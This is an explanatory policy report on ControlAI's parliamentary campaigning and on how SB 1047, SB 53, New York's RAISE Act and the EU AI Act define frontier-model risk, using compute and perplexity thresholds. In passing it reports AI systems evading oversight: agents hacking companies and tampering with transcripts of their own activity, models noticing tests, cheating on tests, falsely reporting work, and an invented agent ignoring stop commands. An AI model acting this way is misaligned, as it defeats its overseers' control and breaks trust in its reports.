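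Both of the argument's premises describe how things are, but its conclusion is about how they should be, so it needs a further premise that the existing standards are justified. García Martínez acknowledges that a critic could call those standards excessive. Few politicians will say that about bridges, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

The comparison is sound on incentives. An aircraft manufacturer knows more about its plane than the passengers do, makes money by selling it sooner, and suffers only part of the harm from a crash. The same is true of an AI company, which is a reason for an outside check whatever the technology. The cheat sheet adds that regulation helped the older industries, because people were willing to take medicines and board planes once they trusted them. This is a useful reply to a legislator who worries about growth.

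The comparison is much weaker on testing. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and a drug trial looks for effects in patients with a particular disease. A frontier model has no single use, there is no agreed test of its safety, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A law that demanded proof of safety no company could supply would amount to a ban. ControlAI would accept this. García Martínez told a reader that its proposed regulator would have the power to prohibit systems for which developers cannot make a robust safety case. But a politician who has just agreed that AI should be treated like aviation may not realise that this could mean a ban.

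Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms. They approve chemotherapy, which is poisonous, because untreated cancer is worse. "Safe" for a drug means that the benefits are worth the risk, and people who disagree about the chance of extinction will not agree on when AI meets that standard.

The timing of the danger differs as well. A bridge harms nobody until people use it, so an inspection before opening day is early enough. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the more powerful of them had reached any customers, so inspecting an AI model just before release could be too late. Clinical trials are a better comparison, because a drug company needs permission before it tests a new compound on people.

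The cheat sheet exaggerates the history when it tells volunteers that the pharmaceutical, nuclear and aviation industries all set standards before deployment. American companies sold medicines for decades before they had to show that new drugs were safe. Congress imposed that requirement in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic had killed more than 100 people. Federal regulation of aircraft began in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A well-informed legislator could reply that safety rules normally follow accidents. A campaigner would answer that the first accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody to write the rules, but that answer relies on the same claim the comparison was meant to make easier to accept.

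Some British peers see the Warnock committee, which considered the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s, as a precedent for limiting superintelligence. Church Times reports that a colleague's remarks about the committee impressed Lord Hunt, a Labour peer. The committee recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, when no laboratory could come close to doing so, and Parliament made the limit law before scientists could exceed it. However, a limit on superintelligence would need a measure as clear as a number of days.

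### Objections in the room

Some objections come from beliefs that a member has never said aloud. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". García Martínez suggests answering with a question, such as whether boards always prevent harm. Most people quickly see that they do not. The cheat sheet gives the example of OpenAI's board, which it claims tried to slow down and was overridden within days. The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week, but its stated reason was that he had not been candid with the directors. The episode is good evidence that a board can lose a fight with its chief executive, but a briefer should not present it as an attempt to slow down.

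Defeatism is harder to deal with. Some members point out that governments have failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and ask how they could manage something as powerful as superintelligence. García Martínez replies that this is why they must act now, before anyone releases a technology that nobody can take back. Her reply gives governments a reason to act soon, but doesn't address whether they are competent to do it. She could add that AI companies should be easier to supervise than the millions of people who can upload a video, because only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need enormous data centres to do it.

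Legislators who have only seen a chatbot produce bad recipes find AI risk implausible. García Martínez has noticed that people are often surprised when ChatGPT writes a speech in their own style, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip teaches more than any polished pitch. Such examples help because someone who thinks the technology is useless will not consider whether it might be dangerous, though they don't show that it is. When people suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, she points to the scientists and former employees who have nothing to sell.

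On China, she argues that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. The cheat sheet states that no country wins if any company builds a superintelligence it cannot control, and cites Cold War nuclear arms treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate. This gives a legislator a reason to want an agreement but does not explain how anyone would catch a country that cheated.

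One of the cheat sheet's replies is wrong. If a legislator says that experts disagree, volunteers are supposed to answer that experts disagree only about the size of the risk, from 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". Yann LeCun puts the risk far below 10%, and the typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey put it at 5%. A staffer could quickly find this out. García Martínez's own advice is to be open about uncertainty, because politicians meet confident people all day and have learned to distrust them.

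### What the campaign got

By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met had signed the statement, although staffers and MPs had told her early on that nobody would put their name to anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest, she writes, because each signer was taking a risk almost alone. The number then rose steadily with each round of briefings. Once it reached 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

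The most thorough assessment, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 signers by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It gives a success rate of about 48.5% among members who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. With a little over 160 meetings, that comes to about 78 signers, so well over a third of the 125 probably signed by email, or in person before the briefing. That fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues, but it also means that many signers did not need a briefing to be persuaded.

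The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that the pitch got better, that signing had become safer, or that members introduced by a friend were already sympathetic.

The same assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians at one of the fastest rates, about 94 a year with roughly three people working on it. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 parliamentarians, all of them MPs, in about a year with help from political insiders and a friendly press. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, and only about 46 of its signers were MPs after 16 months. The People's Pledge therefore recruited MPs, whose support matters most for passing a law, more than twice as fast.

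Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, and Lord Hunt both thanked ControlAI for its support in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, and Fairfax said that it had helped him prepare his speech (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the House of Lords Library, Fairfax was due to ask on 8 January how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about systems that might evade human oversight. On 29 January Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence.

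The record also shows that several speakers repeated the briefers' lines. Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith both quoted the 2023 statement. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Cass tells the House that she can drop some of her quotations because her colleagues have already used them. García Martínez had wanted to give politicians an argument they could repeat, and she succeeded. However, a minister who hears the same quotation from several speakers may suspect that they all got it from one source.

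Neither debate ended in a vote, and the government did not change its position. Three days before the second debate, it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Liz Lloyd, argued in the second debate that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. The campaign's supporters later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill and then a bill of their own.

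One person did nearly all of ControlAI's work in Canada. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), a retrospective by ControlAI's Canadian lead, reports briefings for more than 135 lawmakers between July 2025 and November 2026, and more than 40 public supporters. The text they endorse is stronger than the British one and calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the number of supporters may not match the number of people persuaded in a meeting. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits the campaign with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where the witnesses included two ControlAI staff.

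The American campaign began in mid-2025 and is harder to judge. ControlAI advertises more than 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff". Most must have been for staff, because by lgonza's count ControlAI had met 18 members in about nine months, along with staff at more than 90 offices.

### What the signatures cannot show

People who accept a meeting about AI are probably more curious or worried about it than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5% success rate is weak evidence of what would happen if ControlAI could brief everyone. The 125 signers are about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, and growth in their number may have slowed. The campaign's website still listed "over 125" in August, although the break-ins had been in the news since July. That rounded figure could include some new signers, but probably not many.

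Signing also requires little of a member. It does not commit them to any vote, and the statement is mildly worded. The sentence containing "extinction" says only that others have expressed the concern, so a member could sign in good faith while doubting that AI will ever kill anyone. The British text does not mention a prohibition either. Lgonza nevertheless classes signing as a fairly demanding commitment, because signers publicly call for somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject, though it was probably more demanding for the first ten signers than for the hundredth.

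Nobody knows how many of these politicians would have spoken up without a briefing. García Martínez mentions two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Events in the United States suggest that outside causes can have a large effect. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules within days of the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. By November, 42 senators and 120 House members had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, according to Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026). These totals are rough, because Amram had the AI model Claude do the first round of grading and checked the House results less carefully. They are still far larger than the number of members ControlAI had met by the spring.

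ControlAI could have tested its campaign's effect with little extra effort. It planned to contact every British parliamentarian anyway, so it could have invited a randomly chosen half in the first six months and compared what the two halves said in Parliament. Any difference would have been good evidence of an effect, since chance alone would have decided who got the early invitations. Comparisons with other campaigns can't replace this test, because they show how fast ControlAI collected names, not what those politicians would have done without the campaign.

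Most of the figures also come from the campaign. Lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They used data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that donors should give it more money. They disclose all of this and list many of the weaknesses. The parliamentary record is better evidence, and it confirms that ControlAI helped with the two debates.

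A sceptical reader of García Martínez's post concluded that if a small group can get this much out of politicians with a warning, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should get even more. Lgonza counts 314 meetings about AI between companies or their allies and ministers at Britain's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had none, though it had won over backbenchers and peers, who can question ministers but do not write government policy.

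### Extinction first, or something nearer?

García Martínez rejects the option of having ControlAI ask for meetings about child safety or cybercrime and bring up extinction later. She objects partly on moral grounds, writing that anyone who believes humanity is at risk is "not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact". She also argues on practical grounds that politicians talk to each other, so an advocate who changes the message for each listener will lose their trust.

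ControlAI also says that it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk untouched, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. A legislator recruited through anger about electricity bills might want that moratorium and have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. The drawback of this position is that ControlAI turns away allies who already have a large following.

Other people begin with harms that have already happened. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026) opens with AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsors argue that if researchers cannot stop models from "going rogue", digital infrastructure and other essential systems are in danger. This is a warning about loss of control, but a legislator can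 accept it without imagining the end of humanity. Unlike ControlAI's British supporters, these sponsors had already got laws passed.

Some legislators focus on even more everyday concerns. In June, 203 of them signed a letter against a federal moratorium on state AI rules, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from the Office of Senator Mike Moore. They argue that letting Silicon Valley write its own rules for social media left the industry unaccountable. The announcement gives examples of what states want to regulate, such as AI in health insurance decisions, staff evaluations and election disinformation. The letter gathered more names than ControlAI's British campaign had in 16 months, but the request was easier, since legislators were defending their own powers.

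The two approaches overlap most on national security. ControlAI's British statement mentions it, and the Canadian one makes it the main demand. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a former British defence secretary compares superintelligence to nuclear war in scale and argues that the country's "AI sovereignty" depends on prohibiting it. Treating AI risk as a security issue places it under a ministry with a budget and a tradition of preparing for events that have never happened. It also lets politicians discuss extinction in terms their colleagues already take seriously.

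But the word "sovereignty" can lead a government in the opposite direction. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports two arguments from Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there. She argued that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models and needs to invest seriously in its own, and that companies are racing towards a technology that could threaten humanity's existence. A minister can agree with the first argument, announce some funding and ignore the second. Lloyd had given the Lords much the same answer in January, saying that the way to stay safe was to get ahead.

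## How does a warning become a legal definition?

In June 2024 a committee of the California Assembly held a hearing on SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. The staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The bill's definition of harm does not mention extinction. A prosecutor could hardly prove that a company had raised the chance of extinction by 2%, and no one could bring a case after it happened.

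Legislators have to turn a warning into terms a court can check. They must decide which models the law covers, which harms count, what a company has to do, which events it must report, and what it pays if it breaks the law.

Lawmakers have answered this question differently. Both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later and convened a group of experts, whose advice led to SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote much of it. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, companies can show that they comply with the rules for the largest models by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and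 security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

### Which models?

The American texts all cover a model if its developer used more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train it. This kind of legal cut-off is called a compute threshold. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. If 25,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. California took the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that SB 1047 borrowed other concepts from the order.

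The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk, for example because it has a great many users.

Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, with a formula that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues popularised in 2020:

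training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. To predict one token, the program does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Training would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10^26, and the model would fall below it. A developer close to the threshold could therefore avoid the law by leaving out 6% of its data, and would probably lose very little performance.

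The design of the model matters even more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its training would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold and just over Europe's. The American laws also count the operations a developer uses for later changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training.

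A compute threshold alone could burden a university or a small company, so the American drafters added a financial test. SB 1047 applied only if the computing power for training cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act originally had a $100 million test as well. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the company's revenue instead. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties, but most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

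With the change from costs to revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still avoid the heavier duties. The advantage of using revenue is that it appears in a company's accounts, whereas developers would have estimated the cost of training themselves.

### Which harms?

SB 1047 applied to "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The list ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity". The bill did not specify how many deaths amount to mass casualties.

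SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York now uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

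The figure of 50 came out of negotiation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the first version of the RAISE Act also used 100. No study shows that 50 is the right number, but any definite number lets a company know what it has to plan for.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. If a fraudster used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 people in separate schemes, the losses would total $2 billion, but probably none of the schemes would count. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides, one at a time, probably wouldn't count either. Lost jobs don't count at all. These laws therefore leave out the harms that voters in the message tests cared about most, which other laws have to address.

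Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further. Another analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists exemptions for a fall in share value, for lawful activity by the federal government, and for information that a model repeats in much the same form as a public source. The exemption for public information is sensible, since people could already find that information in a library. But developers could dispute whether it applies when a model collects harmless-looking facts from a hundred public papers and puts them in the right order.

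The European definition of systemic risk contains no figures. Such a risk comes from the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely. The effect may be on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Almost any large harm could qualify, so the code of practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", such as large-scale deception of voters.

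### Writing loss of control as conduct

A court needs evidence of what an AI system did, so SB 1047 borrowed from criminal law. The bill covered cases in which a model acted with limited human oversight and caused death, injury or damage in a way that would be a crime if a human had done it. Most crimes require intent or recklessness, and nobody can establish a model's state of mind. The comparison with a human lets a judge match the model's actions to a known offence without deciding whether the model intended anything.

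SB 53 shortens the list of offences to murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks. Its separate category for a model that evades control does not require a crime, but the law doesn't define evasion. If an agent ignores one instruction to stop and obeys the next, lawyers could disagree about whether it evaded control.

The drafters were more careful about deception. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to get round their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same wording from the amended RAISE Act.

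Without the exception for evaluations, a company that ran tests designed to elicit deception from its own models, as Apollo Research did for several developers, would have to report every instance it found, and it might stop looking. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk excludes trivial cases, such as a coding agent that falsely reports having run a test. But the company is the first to judge whether a case meets that requirement, and it would rather not file a report.

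The European code defines loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An engineer can test this by telling a model to stop, changing its goal halfway through a task or revoking its password, then recording what happens. The code also lists possible sources of the risk, including self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that improves other AI. A company can use the code to learn what to look for before anybody is hurt, whereas the American definitions mostly cover what a model has already done.

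### Which duties?

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a new regulatory board. Courts often decide whether someone took reasonable care, but they can usually compare that person's conduct with an industry's accepted practice. The AI industry had hardly any accepted practice in 2024, so developers could not have been sure what the law required until somebody sued.

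Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under SB 53: a developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but the law does not specify how safe a model must be.

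A company that promises little and keeps its promise has complied with SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no regular way to find out whether companies keep even these promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which makes tips more likely. Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act has no such protection.

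New York legislators originally voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The amended act drops the ban and copies California's requirements for frameworks and reports. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator. Large developers must send this office a statement of who owns them every two years, and they must pay a share of its costs. A company that operates a frontier model without filing the statement can be fined $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for developers of this size.

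European law goes further and requires developers of the largest models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. The code's signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This is close to SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, except that the company proposes the standard and the Commission's AI Office can challenge it.

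### What triggers a report, and what does silence cost?

The table compares the laws as they stood on 5 December 2026. California's figures also appear in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which gives New York's pre-amendment figures.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
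| Status | Never law | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Size test | Training compute costing over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
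| Deaths | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 | No number |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | No figure |
| Listed risks | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model; comparable harms | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Same as SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
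| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Congress could still displace all the state laws. The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

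The reporting periods also start at different points. California gives a company 15 days after it discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion.

State penalties are small, but European ones can be enormous. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company earns in less than half an hour. An amendment cut New York's planned fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A large developer might well worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from an injured customer than about the state fines.

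### One incident, two answers

An invented case shows how much the wording matters. Larkfield, a company that earns $2 billion a year, sells a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A Dutch water company uses the model as an agent and asks it to reduce the electricity bill. The agent overrides the safety limits on the pumps, ignores two commands to stop, and burns the pumps out. About 60,000 homes lose water for three days and the damage comes to $40 million, but nobody is hurt.

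Under SB 53, Larkfield probably has nothing to report. Forty million dollars is far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The clause on deception doesn't apply either, because the agent ignored its user's commands rather than deceiving its developer about what it was doing.

The AI Act requires Larkfield to report the incident. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. The code allows 15 days to report harm to property but only two to report disrupted infrastructure. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the disruption was reversible because the water came back, but they would be wise to report within two days anyway.

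Now suppose that a burst pipe breaks a technician's arm. If the incident counts as loss of control, a term SB 53 leaves undefined, the injury means Larkfield must report it to California within 15 days, although the $40 million in damage alone did not require a report.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One of the law's late amendments had limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and nobody had been injured. The clause on deception seems to fit the facts better, because the agents tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity during a test of hacking, not of deception. But that clause would still have required someone to show a materially increased catastrophic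 risk.

SB 1047 would have fitted the case better. Its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the order a response to alarm over rogue AI. The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state rather than the companies would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models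 during training as well as before release. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement.

The proposed cap shows how hard it will be to write a legal definition. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". If a statute used those words, a company could avoid the cap by having one employee approve the design. A stricter version might limit the share of research that AI systems do with only high-level supervision, which Anthropic already estimates for its own work. But Anthropic bases its estimate on ratings by its own models, and a company facing a legal limit would have good reason to overstate its staff's contribution.

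### Does counting operations measure danger?

Newsom's main argument for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. For example, a small model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses could help somebody design a virus, while a general-purpose model that writes good marketing copy might take a hundred times as much compute to train.

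Compute also measures how much calculation goes into training a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. If a new method triples training efficiency, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train can be matched with only 10^26, the legal threshold. The models that fit under a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year.

This problem became much more concrete on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic published Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). As *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out, the article shows that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. An employee confirmed that the figure includes training after the first stage. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

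Read literally, SB 53 doesn't treat such a model as a frontier model. Anthropic would still have the duties of a frontier developer if any of its other models exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, do. But the law would not require a safety report for the release of a smaller Claude model, and it might not require Anthropic to report the incident if that model escaped. The European threshold would cover any smaller model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

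Supporters of the compute threshold reasonably reply to part of this that it only selects which developers to question, much as a tax authority audits large firms more often without believing that every large firm cheats. The threshold exempts nearly all developers, including almost every start-up and university, and does not require agreement about what makes a model dangerous. A company can also calculate its total compute before training starts, and would find it hard to hide thousands of chips running for months. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

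A legislature can also change the threshold. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself. But a lower threshold would cover more companies and more harmless models, so lowering it only works while the dangerous models are still among those trained with the most computing power.

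The reply does not address Newsom's concern about small specialised models, which would need a separate law, perhaps based on the data developers use. It also does little about models that become more dangerous after training, when users give them more time to reason or connect them to new tools. A revenue test could help with models below the 10^26 compute threshold. Legislators could drop that threshold for companies that already meet the definition of a large frontier developer, and apply the duties to each company's most capable models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

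### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring something closer to intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that developers should track how well their models predict text, which is usually measured by perplexity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits.

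Testers calculate perplexity by showing a model text it has not seen and noting the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of those probabilities, change the sign, and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have. Researchers often quote the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity and contains the same information.

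A perplexity limit would fix the worst fault of a compute threshold. If a new method predicts equally well with a third of the operations, the operation count falls but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity much better than compute for this reason, but doubted that it is exactly the right measure.

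Nearly everybody objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's own graph, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

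Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate this gap from models whose weights anyone can download. He compared their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure it is. With pretraining capped, these companies would put their money and best researchers into the later stages, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

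One of Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss is that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. A system that learns by trial and reward can learn to get the reward by cheating, and pretraining involves much less pressure to cheat.

He also thinks the measure is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company that builds an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler tricks would be harder to spot. A company could also make its figures hard to compare with anyone else's without trying to game the measure, because it could have a good technical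 reason to split words into tokens differently or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep discovering better methods while it lasted. If the companies then relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, they could apply all those methods at once and recover much of the lost time. Thieves or rival countries could use the stored discoveries even sooner. The same problem affects most ways of slowing AI down, including limits on computing power.

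They support the proposal anyway, and would like it more if it also restricted research into better pretraining. They argue that even a temporary delay would help, and that a crude common standard would give companies something to improve. Kaplan is less enthusiastic, but he responded to Pachocki's graph by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Companies seldom give competitors such a clear view of their progress, and this disclosure may matter more than the choice of metric.

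A legislature could not enact Pachocki's proposal as it stands. He offers a way to measure models and the principle that nobody should cross a limit until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. Larsen and colleagues observe that he names no adjudicator. A statute would also need to specify the limit, a penalty, and a standard set of texts that companies could not train on. The most difficult clause would be the one that lets a company proceed. A judge can compare two perplexity scores, but "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" has no unit of measurement, and each company would say its own ability was good enough.

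## What are legislators being asked to do?

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals about frontier models range from a request to look at a new model before its release to a ban on building superintelligence. They respond to different fears. For example, a test before release might catch a model that would help someone make a weapon, but it would come too late to stop a model from escaping the laboratory during training.

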